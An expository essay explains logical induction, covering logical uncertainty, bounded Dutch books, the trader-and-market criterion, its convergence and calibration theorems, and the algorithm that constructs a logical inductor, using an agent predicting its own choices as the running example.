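# Logical induction and an agent's beliefs about its own actions

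## Why an agent needs probabilities for facts it could compute

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat each probability as the price of a bet on the statement. They require that no betting strategy a computer can work out quickly can win unlimited money against those prices while risking only a limited amount. The statements include claims about what a given computer program will output, so an agent that is a program can use the method to forecast its own actions. If the agent acts on these probabilities, the forecast becomes one of the causes of the action.

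Suppose a program has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill each day. Its code and inputs determine the choice before it starts computing. But the program has no general way to learn what it will choose except by finishing the computation, which is the same as deciding.

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) sketches a proof that any general method of predicting "deciders" must sometimes take longer than the deciders take. A decider is anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision. Suppose some method could report how any decider will answer any yes-or-no question, in no more time than the decider has. Someone could then use the method to construct a new decider, g. Given the description of a decider k, g works out how k would answer a question consisting of k's own description, and gives the opposite answer. Since the method is fast enough, g also finishes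 in time, so g is one of the deciders that the method covers. But if g is given its own description, it must give the opposite of the answer it gives, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

The proof concerns general methods, so many individual decisions can still be easy to foresee. Lloyd recalls agonising over a lunch menu while his wife knew what he would order. An outsider with a faster computer may also be able to predict the agent's decision, since the underlying theorem only rules out simulating a program in significantly fewer steps than the program itself uses, as Scott Aaronson notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). But the agent is limited to its own speed, so until it has finished deciding, it can at best guess its decision with some degree of confidence.

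### Two kinds of not knowing

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer may know exactly what algorithm it runs and still not know the output. If the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, her uncertainty is empirical, and she has to look at the coin to resolve it. But suppose the machine computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even. She then has all the information she needs and lacks only the time to work out the answer. This is logical uncertainty, which concerns statements that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed or proved.

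People deal with logical uncertainty all the time, usually without difficulty. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a blog post for mathematicians, Yuan (2016) asks for the 10^100th digit of pi. Nobody has the computing power to find it, and nearly everyone would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth. They would do so even though the digit is not random and mathematicians have not even proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. Similarly, before checking a very large number N for divisors, number theorists give it a probability of roughly 1/ln N of being prime. The agent's guess about which bill it will take is another example of logical uncertainty.

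Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow an agent to be uncertain about facts it could compute. One of its basic laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds. Let B be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose it is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, in the logician's sense that the first can't be true while the second is false. So B must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If B is false, the same argument shows that its negation has probability 1, so B has probability 0. In neither case can an agent that hasn't computed the digit give B a probability of one tenth. The argument works for every theorem, however long its proof, so a reasoner that obeys the laws of probability must already be certain of every logical consequence of what it believes. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

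An obvious repair is to enforce Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. Several people have proposed versions of this, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it leaves open the main question of what the probabilities should be before then.

### What omniscience does to a decision

Unrealistic standards are not the only problem for an agent. Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to represent how much an agent wants an outcome. They rate an act by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the act. If utility is measured in dollars, a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of winning $10 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so a sure $5 is better.

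The probability of an outcome given an act is Pr(outcome and act) divided by Pr(act). In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant apply this to a logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code. Such an agent is certain which bill it will take. If it will take the $10, then the probability of taking the $5 is zero, and the expected utility of the $5 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare the two acts. Omniscience makes this problem unavoidable, but Demski and Garrabrant add that giving up omniscience does not remove it by itself, since a limited agent may also become certain of its own act.

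### Turning "what will I do?" into arithmetic

To assign a probability to its own action, an agent needs a precise statement about that action. Logicians write such statements as formal sentences, which are strings of symbols built by fixed rules of grammar, such as "for every x there is a y with y > x". A theory is a set of axioms used to prove other sentences. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. One of its easiest theorems is "1 + 1 = 2".

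Peano arithmetic is a theory of numbers, but its formulas can also describe what programs do. For every program that turns one number into another and always halts, there is a formula with two blanks, one for the input and one for the output, such that for each input the theory proves exactly which output fits. For a program that doubles its input, the formula could be "y = x + x". If the input x is 3, the theory proves that the output y must be 6. More complicated programs need longer formulas, but the formula can always be written without running the program. "Program A outputs 10 on day 5,000" is a fairly short sentence even if A would need a century to produce its output. If A is the agent, that sentence is about its future choice.

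Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that proofs also have number codes, so arithmetic has sentences about what arithmetic can prove. Levine comes to logical uncertainty through programs that cooperate with another program only after finding a proof that it will cooperate with them. Such a program either finds a proof within the allotted time or doesn't, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence before any proof exists.

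### The bookmaker who has done the sums

Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) used bets to argue that a person's confidence should obey the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to a person but together lose her money however things turn out. Suppose she would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a particular digit of pi is odd, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is even. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20, pays out $1 on the winning ticket, and keeps 20 cents. He could not have done this if her two prices had added up to $1. A person whose confidence obeys the laws of probability is protected from every Dutch book.

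However, complete protection against Dutch books would require an agent to know every logical fact, which is too much to demand. Suppose she sells two tickets, one paying $1 if a digit is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even, and prices each at 50 cents so that the prices add up to $1. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found it odd can buy the "odd" ticket for 50 cents and collect $1. The digit could not have been even, so she was certain to lose money, and by de Finetti's standard he has made a Dutch book against her. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits this objection to the philosopher Ellery Eells (1990).

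According to Garrabrant and colleagues, I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience, and he proposed a weaker standard for limited reasoners. Haim Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities on logical sentences in 1964. In 1967 Leonard Savage asked for a theory that accounts for the effort that thinking takes, and Ian Hacking looked for a milder ban on Dutch books. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, all then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed such a ban in 2016. It covers only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can produce in a reasonable time. They list twelve properties of good reasoning and show that their method has all of them. They built in only two, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no such bookmaker can exploit them, and the other ten follow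 from these.

### Ideal probabilities that no program computes

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no program can compute the ideal, omniscient probabilities, however slowly, if they also meet a natural requirement from Gaifman's 1964 work. The requirement is that the probability that some number has a given property equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. If all theorems of Peano arithmetic also get probability 1, then every true sentence of arithmetic must get probability 1 and every false one 0, whether or not anyone could prove it. Alfred Tarski had shown that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences, so these probabilities cannot be defined within arithmetic, and therefore no program can compute them.

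If we drop Gaifman's requirement and ask only that theorems get probability 1 and that the probabilities of incompatible sentences add up, we can define such probabilities, but still no program can compute them. The best available procedure makes successive guesses that converge to the right value, without ever indicating how close they are. Mercier and colleagues think this has no practical use for finite reasoners.

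Their complaint also applies, to some extent, to logical induction. Its prices also converge to coherent probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that they have only poor bounds on how fast. But their criterion constrains the prices along the way as well as their limit, because a trader could profit from prices that repeatedly ignored an easily computed pattern. This is still a long-run guarantee, and it implies little about the prices on any particular day.

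### Forecasts that defeat themselves

So far the agent's action has seemed like another digit of pi. But an action can depend on what the agent believes about it, while a digit of pi stays the same whatever anyone believes. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe a map of a road that is still under construction, whose builders can see the map and try to prove it wrong. Every version of the map will be wrong, however much the mapmaker knows about roads.

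An agent can both predict its own action and choose that action based on the prediction. Let p be the probability it gives to taking the $5 bill. Suppose its program takes the $5 whenever p is below one half, and the $10 otherwise. If p is 10%, it will certainly take the $5, and if p is 90%, it will take the $10. Whatever p is, the forecast is off by at least one half.

Extra computing power does not help with this problem, though it does with Lloyd's. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Alice can predict Bob with only a little more computing power than he has, so long as she does not tell him her prediction before he acts. An agent that consults a forecast of its own actions cannot hide that forecast from itself. It also cannot easily do without the forecast when other agents are present. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*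 that to predict other agents well, an agent must take account of what they predict about it. The researchers therefore design agents that forecast their own actions along with everything else.

Let f(p) be the probability that the agent takes the $5 once its forecast is p. A forecast is correct if f(p) = p, so a correct forecast exists exactly when f has a fixed point, an input that the function returns unchanged. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a closed cube of any finite dimension to itself has at least one fixed point.

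In one dimension, the cube is the interval from 0 to 1, and the graph of f can be drawn inside a unit square along with the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph begins on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because f is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there f(p) = p. The contrary agent's graph never meets the diagonal because it runs along the top of the square and then jumps to the bottom at p = 0.5. If a straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51 replaces the jump, the graph crosses the diagonal at exactly 0.5. The problem has more dimensions when the agent forecasts many sentences at once and its response to one forecast depends on the others. A list of n probabilities is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and Brouwer's theorem covers that case as well.

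Garrabrant and colleagues encounter the same jump with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers profit at any price below 50 cents, and sellers profit at any price of 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the sentence as it is but require each bettor's orders to change continuously with the prices, as though he could read prices only to a limited precision. If he buys at one price and sells at another, there must then be a price in between at which he does neither.

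## The market, the traders and the rule that no trader may win for ever

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the reasoner as a person who fills in a very large spreadsheet. Each row stands for a sentence of a formal language and each column for a day. On day n she fills in the nth column with a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. If she writes 0.75, she must trade shares in that sentence at 75 cents with anyone who asks. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The market is the whole sequence of columns. A program must be able to compute it, and the prices must be ratios of whole numbers, but nothing so far requires them to be sensible.

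The spreadsheet records only her beliefs so far. If she notices that a sentence such as "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true exactly when it has an even number of ones, she can have her computer fill in the cells for as many such sentences each day as time allows.

### Proofs and possible worlds

Facts reach the market through a deductive process, a computable procedure that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never removes one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A public database of machine-checked proofs submitted by mathematicians would also work.

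On any given day the list leaves most sentences open, and some sentences will never appear on it, nor will their negations. Garrabrant and colleagues value shares in these sentences using worlds, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is consistent with the day's list if it makes everything on the list true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so that A and "not A" never get the same label. Consistency requires nothing more, so a world may make the 87,653rd digit of pi both a 7 and an 8 until the list rules this out. The requirement has to be this weak so that a computer can check it. For finitely many sentences, a computer can go through the combinations of true and false, but no program can check consistency with everything that follows from Peano arithmetic.

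A share in a sentence that the list has not yet settled is worth $1 in some of these worlds and nothing in others. As the list grows, fewer worlds remain, and once it settles a sentence, shares in that sentence have the same value in every remaining world.

### What a trader may do

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy names finitely many sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy at any prices the market sets. A negative number means a sale. The formulas may contain fractions and the prices of that day and earlier days, combined by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a "safe" reciprocal, 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. For example, let a be the price of one sentence on day 6 and b the price of another on day 7. With the formula max(0, a − b), the trader buys 0.3 of a share if a is 50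 cents and b is 20 cents, and nothing if b is the higher price.

A trader pays for its shares at once. If a strategy buys xᵢ shares of sentence φᵢ on day n, its value in a world W is the sum of

xᵢ × (W(φᵢ) − Pₙ(φᵢ))

over all the sentences it names, where Pₙ(φᵢ) is the price and W(φᵢ) is 1 if the sentence is true in W and 0 if it is false. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so it is $2.47 out of pocket. In a world with ordinary sums where Goldbach's conjecture is true, the four shares bring in $4 and the trader owes $1 on the share it sold, for a gain of 53 cents. If the conjecture is false, it gains $1.53.

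The criterion concerns only efficiently computable traders, which compute their strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The number of steps can grow each day but can't exceed some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mostly for convenience. A stricter limit such as n² would give a less capable market that needs less computing time.

### Why the orders must be continuous

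All four operations are continuous, so a small change in prices can only produce a small change in orders. This rules out a trader that buys a share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. Such a trader would gain at least 50 cents a day, whatever the prices, if each day brought a new sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents.

Now let the trader buy 100 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p, up to a maximum of one share bought or sold. (The cap is easy to build, since the smaller of two numbers is −max(−x, −y).) The trader still buys a whole share at 49 cents and sells a whole share at 51 cents, but it buys only half a share at 49.5 cents and does nothing at 50 cents. The market can therefore set the price at 50 cents and lose nothing to this trader. The slope can be as steep as needed, as long as there is no jump. This restriction is minor, since most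 of the strategies below are easiest to describe with sharp thresholds, and the full proofs replace each threshold with a steep slope.

### The criterion

After each day's trades, a trader has a net worth, counting both cash and shares, in every world consistent with that day's list. Garrabrant and colleagues call these values the plausible assessments of the trader's net worth. The trader exploits the market if its plausible assessments, taken over all days and all such worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. This means that its debt never exceeds some fixed sum, even in the worst plausible world, while its net worth in the best plausible worlds eventually exceeds any given figure.

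Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence first appears on the list on day 11. After day 10 the trader has paid $5 for ten shares, so in a world where the sentence is false it is down $5, its largest possible loss. On day 11 it owns eleven shares that cost $5.50 and are worth $11 in every remaining world. It gains another 50 cents each day after that, so it exploits the market. If the proof had taken until day 1,000,001, the trader could have been down $500,000 before then, but it would still exploit the market because its possible loss would still be limited to a fixed sum.

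A trader can also win on sentences that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute A or B individually, but can prove "A or B". A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. The trader can repeat the purchase for as long as the market offers these prices. It doesn't have to estimate how likely either sentence is, because the trade is profitable whenever the two prices add up to less than $1.

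A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

The criterion forbids only unlimited winnings, so a trader may take a million dollars from a logical inductor as long as its total winnings stay below some finite limit. For the same reason, a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets all its prices on day 23 to zero. All the guarantees below therefore concern what happens eventually.

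### Prices settle down

The proofs of these guarantees all work by contradiction. If the prices lacked the guaranteed property, one could describe an efficient trader that would profit from this for ever, which the rule forbids.

The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges. If a price didn't converge, there would be two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, and the price would fall below the lower one and rise above the upper one infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price dropped below 40 cents and sell it the next time the price exceeded 60 cents. It would make at least 20 cents on each swing and never have more than 40 cents at stake. It would not have to predict when the swings come, but it would need the right levels in its code. The criterion applies to every efficient trader, including the one with those levels, so it rules out this endless profit.

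The full proof uses a continuous version of the trader, which starts buying as the price falls below 45 cents and owns a full share by 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60, so it earns at least 10 cents a swing. It must also never own more than one share. A trader that bought ten shares on the first swing, a hundred on the second and a thousand on the third would profit every time, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

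Similar traders make the final prices obey the laws of probability. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about 5 cents each time without risk. So the price of every theorem converges to $1, and for the same reason the price of every refutable sentence converges to zero. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that their prices settle at 50 and 20 cents while "A or B" settles at 80. Once the list rules out A and B together, a trader can sell "A or B" for 80 cents and buy both A and B for 70. The shares in A and B will together pay exactly what the trader owes on "A or B", so it keeps 10 cents, and it can repeat the trade every day. The price of "A or B" must therefore converge to the sum of the other two prices.

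For sentences that nobody can prove or refute, the limit of the price lies strictly between zero and $1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. The number of shares it holds would keep growing, and there is always a plausible world in which each is worth $1. The trader will never collect this money, but the definition of exploitation requires only plausible gains. If the price rose towards $1 instead, a trader could sell in the same way.

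### Theorems before their proofs

Convergence alone is easy to achieve. A reasoner could price every sentence at $0 until the deductive process proves it, then raise the price to $1. Her prices for theorems would all converge to $1, but she would learn nothing from them that the deductive process had not already shown.

A logical inductor has to do better than this. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input n, but there is no general proof that it always will. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program on n, but suppose its proof appears on the list only on day 2ⁿ. The proof of φ₃₀ then arrives after more than a billion days. Even so, the price of φₙ on day n converges to $1 as n grows, by a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. The same holds for any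 sequence of theorems that a program can list in polynomial time, however long their proofs are.

To see why, suppose the price of φₙ on day n were below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof to appear, gain at least 5 cents, and then look for the next sentence priced below 95 cents. It risks less than $1 at any time and wins infinitely often. Every day it spends a limited number of steps checking whether the list has settled its last purchase, and it keeps waiting if it can't tell, so it doesn't need to work out how long the proof will take.

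Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and G. H. Hardy, who checked them. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy has reason to trust the next one before he can prove it. Pairing the nth sentence with day n is fairly arbitrary. A program that can list one provable sentence a day can also list two a day, or n² by day n, and the theorem applies to the faster list too.

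Prices can also follow a pattern when nobody knows the individual answers. For the same program, consider the three sentences "the output on input n is 0", "… is 1" and "… is 2". Their prices on day n must add up to nearly $1 for large n. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying all three when their total price is too low, or selling all three when it is too high, because exactly one of them will pay $1. For an agent forecasting its choice among several acts, this means that the probabilities of those acts will at least add up to nearly one.

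The market may correct its prices very slowly, since the trader above may wait a billion days between purchases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders would correct them faster, but they also prove that no program can compute a general timetable. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the prices against the timetable for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below $1, so for some margin we would eventually see the price too far from $1 after the day named. This search would decide for every sentence whether Peano arithmetic proves it, which no program can do.

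### Right on average

Provability induction covers sequences in which every sentence is true. A sequence of sentences about an agent's own actions will usually contain some true sentences and some false ones, since the agent takes the $10 bill on some days and the $5 bill on others. For these mixed sequences, we would like the prices to be right on average.

Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that a program can list in polynomial time and that the deductive process will eventually prove or refute. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. Give each day a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, such that the weights add up to infinity. The weights pick out the days to examine. They may depend on the prices through the same kind of formula that traders use, so one can examine all days, or only even-numbered ones, or those on which the price was around 80 cents. The average error up to day n is

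Bₙ = [w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The theorem of recurring unbiasedness states that zero is a limit point of Bₙ, the average error. This error comes as close to zero as one likes infinitely often, but it may drift away in between. If it converges, it converges to zero. So if the share of true sentences on days when the price was close to 80 cents converges, its limit is close to 80%.

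The proof again uses a trader, this time a patient one. Suppose all the weights are 1. For large n, one more day hardly changes the average error, so the average cannot jump from one side of zero to the other. If it doesn't keep returning to zero, it must eventually stay on one side. Suppose that from day 1,000 onwards, the average price to date is always at least 10 cents too low. Buying one share a day from then on is not safe, because the early days may have caused the whole error. But by day 20,000 the average error is still at least 10 cents, so the sentences up to that day are worth at least $2,000 more than their prices. The first 1,000 days account for at most $1,000 of this, since no price can be more than $1 too low. The remaining 19,000 days must account for at least $1,000, which is more than 5 cents a sentence.

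A trader can therefore buy 1/19,000 of a share on each of those days. It spends less than $1 and ends up more than 5 cents ahead. When the deductive process has settled all 19,000 sentences, the trader starts a new stretch, again nineteen times as long as everything before it. It gains at least 5 cents on every stretch and never risks more than $1, so it exploits the market.

No proof could show that the average error always converges to zero, because Garrabrant and colleagues have an example in which it should not. They group sentences into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster states that one particular digit of pi, much too far out to compute in time, is even. The sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents. But each new cluster contains about nine tenths of all the sentences so far. If its digit turns out to be even, then by the end of the cluster the prices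 have been 40 to 50 cents too low on average. If the next cluster's digit is odd, then by the end of that cluster they have been 40 to 50 cents too high on average. The average error crosses zero in between, as the theorem requires, but never converges to it. No trader can profit from this, because none can tell how a cluster will turn out until long after it is over.

Prompt feedback removes the difficulty. Suppose we examine only certain days, and a program can compute whether each of those days' sentences was true, taking a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of the next examined day. Then Bₙ converges to zero, however irregular the pattern of true and false sentences is.

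This condition can be hard for an agent to meet. Suppose computing the agent's action on day n takes 2ⁿ steps. Feedback from one day is then not available the next day, but it does arrive in time if we examine only days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each number is 2 to the power of the one before. For example, the action on day 4 takes 16 steps to compute, so it is available by day 16. The average error of the agent's self-forecasts on these days converges to zero. For the days in between, the agent has only the weaker guarantee.

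### Digits of pi

The criterion may seem to ask too much of a reasoner with limited time. For all sufficiently large n, a logical inductor's price on day n for the sentence "the nth binary digit of pi is 1" must be close to $1 if the sentence is true and close to zero if it is false. The inductor can't price each sentence at 50 cents until it has computed the digit, although that seems reasonable because nobody knows of any pattern in these digits.

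The market learns the binary digits of pi because computing the nth digit takes only polynomial time in n. On day n a trader can work out the digit and write down whichever of the two sentences, "the digit is 1" or "the digit is 0", is true. That gives an efficient list of theorems, so provability induction applies. The market only has to get right what an efficient trader can calculate that day, which doesn't require finding a hidden pattern in pi.

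Garrabrant and colleagues prove a separate theorem that covers sentences about digits of pi at positions that grow much faster than n. They use the Ackermann function, which in its usual form gives the positions 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3. For n = 4 the position is too large for anyone to write out its digits. "The decimal digit of pi at the nth of these positions is a 7" is still a short sentence, but no known method can determine in time polynomial in n whether it is true. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences converges to p on every selection of days that the weights described above can pick out. For such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p. If it kept falling below p by some fixed amount, a trader could buy on those days, never having more than one unsettled share at a time. About a fraction p of its shares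 would pay $1, so its average payout would be more than the average price it paid.

So if the digits at these positions look random to every efficient trader, which nobody has proved, the market prices each sentence near 10 cents on its day. Each sentence's price still goes to zero or $1 eventually, when the deductive process reaches it. With a slightly more general version of the theorem, the sentences in the clusters get prices near 50 cents, even though their average error never settles. The market therefore behaves in the way needed to answer the objection whenever the traders cannot predict the answer.

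The objection is stronger when applied to the market's own running time. A single market has to withstand traders that use n² steps, traders that use n¹⁰⁰ steps, and all the others, so no logical inductor runs in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could compute the day's prices before placing its orders. It could then trade on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents, and buy a fixed amount if the price is below 50 cents or sell a fixed amount if it isn't. A fixed order doesn't vary with the price, so it is continuous, and the trader would win at least 50 cents every time. Stricter limits on the traders would reduce the computation the market needs, but a limit of n² steps would not bring the prices of sentences about pi's binary digits back to 50 cents, because the fastest known methods compute the first n digits in fewer steps.

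Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare these inductors with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that has been a useful standard for practical methods. The reasoner in their theory is bounded in that she doesn't know every logical consequence of her beliefs, but she needs far more computing time than any of the traders who bet against her.

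## How the algorithm finds each day's prices

The criterion rules out prices that an efficient trader could exploit, but it gives no method for finding prices that meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day their algorithm runs a growing collection of traders, adds up their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing. Although the orders depend on the prices, the algorithm can work with them before any price exists because each trading strategy is a formula.

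The algorithm has three subroutines. MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader. Budgeter keeps a trader from losing more than a fixed sum. TradingFirm gives each efficient trader a budget and combines them all into one large trader, which it passes to MarketMaker.

### Prices against a single trader

MarketMaker takes a strategy for day n and the prices from all earlier days. It returns a price for each sentence that appears in the strategy and a price of zero for every other sentence.

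To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that adjusts prices. If a sentence has price p, and the trader orders x shares of it at the current prices, the new price is

max(0, min(1, p + x)).

The map adds the number of shares the trader buys of each sentence to that sentence's price, subtracts the number it sells, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Adding shares to a price makes no economic sense, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, but the proof only needs the map to be continuous. The map is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. If the strategy names m sentences, their prices form a point in an m-dimensional cube. The map sends this cube into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

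At the fixed point no price moves. For a given sentence, this may be because the trader orders nothing. If the trader buys, its order would push the price up, so the price must already be at the upper limit of $1. If the trader sells, the price must already be zero. A share bought for $1 is never worth more than $1, and a share sold for nothing never brings the seller a profit. So for every sentence φ with price P(φ), and every world W,

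x × (W(φ) − P(φ)) ≤ 0.

The value of the whole strategy is the sum of these terms, so the trader gains nothing in any world.

Suppose the order comes from two traders who bet on the same sentence, priced at p dollars. The first orders 0.8 − p shares, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. The second orders 3 × (0.4 − p) shares, so it buys below 40 cents and sells above, and its order changes three times as much when the price changes. Together they order 2 − 4p shares, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price, the first trader buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3. The price is the average of 80 and 40 cents, with the second trader's 40 cents counted three times.

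If a new trader joins and buys one share at any price, the combined order becomes 3 − 4p and the price rises to 75 cents. If the new trader buys three shares instead, the combined order is 5 − 4p, which is positive at every price up to $1, so the only fixed point is $1. The new trader pays $3 for shares that can never be worth more than $3, so it can't profit. The other two traders sell 2 shares between them, and the market maker supplies the third. The market maker receives $1 for this share and will never owe more than $1 on it.

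The map has a fixed point, but applying it repeatedly may not lead there. With only the first two traders, the map sends a price p to 2 − 3p, cut off at 0 and 1. A price of 60 cents goes to 20 cents, then to $1, then to zero, and keeps alternating between $1 and zero.

The adjustment map can also have many fixed points. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares the price p of a sentence with the price q of its double negation. It orders q − p shares of the sentence and p − q shares of the double negation. If the prices are 30 and 70 cents, it buys 0.4 of a share of the sentence and sells 0.4 of a share of the double negation, and gains 16 cents in every world where the two have the same truth value. The adjustment map swaps the two prices, so any pair of equal prices is a fixed point. The trader forces the prices to be equal without estimating whether the sentence is true.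 A trader can therefore contribute by correcting a single inconsistency in the prices, which Garrabrant and colleagues consider an important difference from the usual ways of combining experts, in which each expert has to predict the outcome.

### Prices a computer can write down

A fixed point may require irrational prices. If a trader orders 0.5 − p² shares, its order is zero only when p is the square root of one half, about 0.7071. Market prices must be ratios of whole numbers, so MarketMaker searches for an approximation. It tries lists of rational prices for the named sentences in a fixed order until it finds one that limits the strategy's gain to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. If the strategy names m sentences, MarketMaker has to check at most 2ᵐ combinations of true and false for each list.

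The search always ends because the largest gain over all these combinations varies continuously with the prices and is zero or less at the fixed point. That gain is therefore below 2⁻ⁿ at every list of rational prices close enough to the fixed point.

At a price of 70 cents, the trader that orders 0.5 − p² shares buys 0.01 of a share and gains 0.3 cents if the sentence is true. This is within the day 8 limit of about 0.39 cents. On day 9 the limit drops to about 0.2 cents, so MarketMaker needs a closer price, such as 70.7 cents.

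Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, calls the resulting prices the trader's "fair prices", at which it mostly abstains from betting. Fletcher also says that any shares the trader buys will cost more than 1 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and any it sells will sell for less than 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The proof does not guarantee these limits. In the example, the trader buys at 70 cents, and its gain is small only because its order is small.

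The daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. A trader can therefore never gain more than $1 in total from a market that MarketMaker sets against it. This holds for every trader, however slowly it computes its strategies. It also holds for every deductive process, because MarketMaker doesn't use the list of proved sentences. It limits the trader's gains in all worlds, including those in which A and "not A" are both true.

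### Why traders need budgets

A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, but MarketMaker accepts only one strategy a day. Giving MarketMaker the sum of several traders' strategies would not be enough, because one trader could keep winning forever at another's expense while the sum gained nothing.

Suppose the list has already refuted "1 + 1 = 3". Each day, at a price of p dollars, a foolish trader orders 1 − p shares of this sentence and a clever trader sells p shares. The combined order is 1 − 2p, so MarketMaker sets the price at 50 cents, where the order is zero. The foolish trader buys half a share from the clever one and loses 25 cents. The clever trader gains 25 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market, although MarketMaker breaks even.

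Budgeter prevents this. It takes a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number, along with the trader's strategies up to day n and the prices up to day n − 1, and returns a modified strategy for day n. If the trader was down b dollars or more on some earlier day, in any world consistent with that day's list, Budgeter returns an empty strategy. Otherwise, for each world consistent with today's list, it compares what today's order would lose with the money the trader has left, which is b plus the value of all its earlier trades in that world. If the loss is greater than the money left in some world, Budgeter divides the whole order by the largest ratio of loss to money left.

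For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $5 is $3 down in the worst plausible world and wants to buy eight shares at 50 cents each. It could lose another $4 in that world but has only $2 left, so Budgeter halves the order to four shares.

With a budget of $1, the foolish trader loses 25 cents a day for four days and then stops. Only the clever trader's order of −p remains, so the price falls to zero. The clever trader has won $1 and wins nothing after that.

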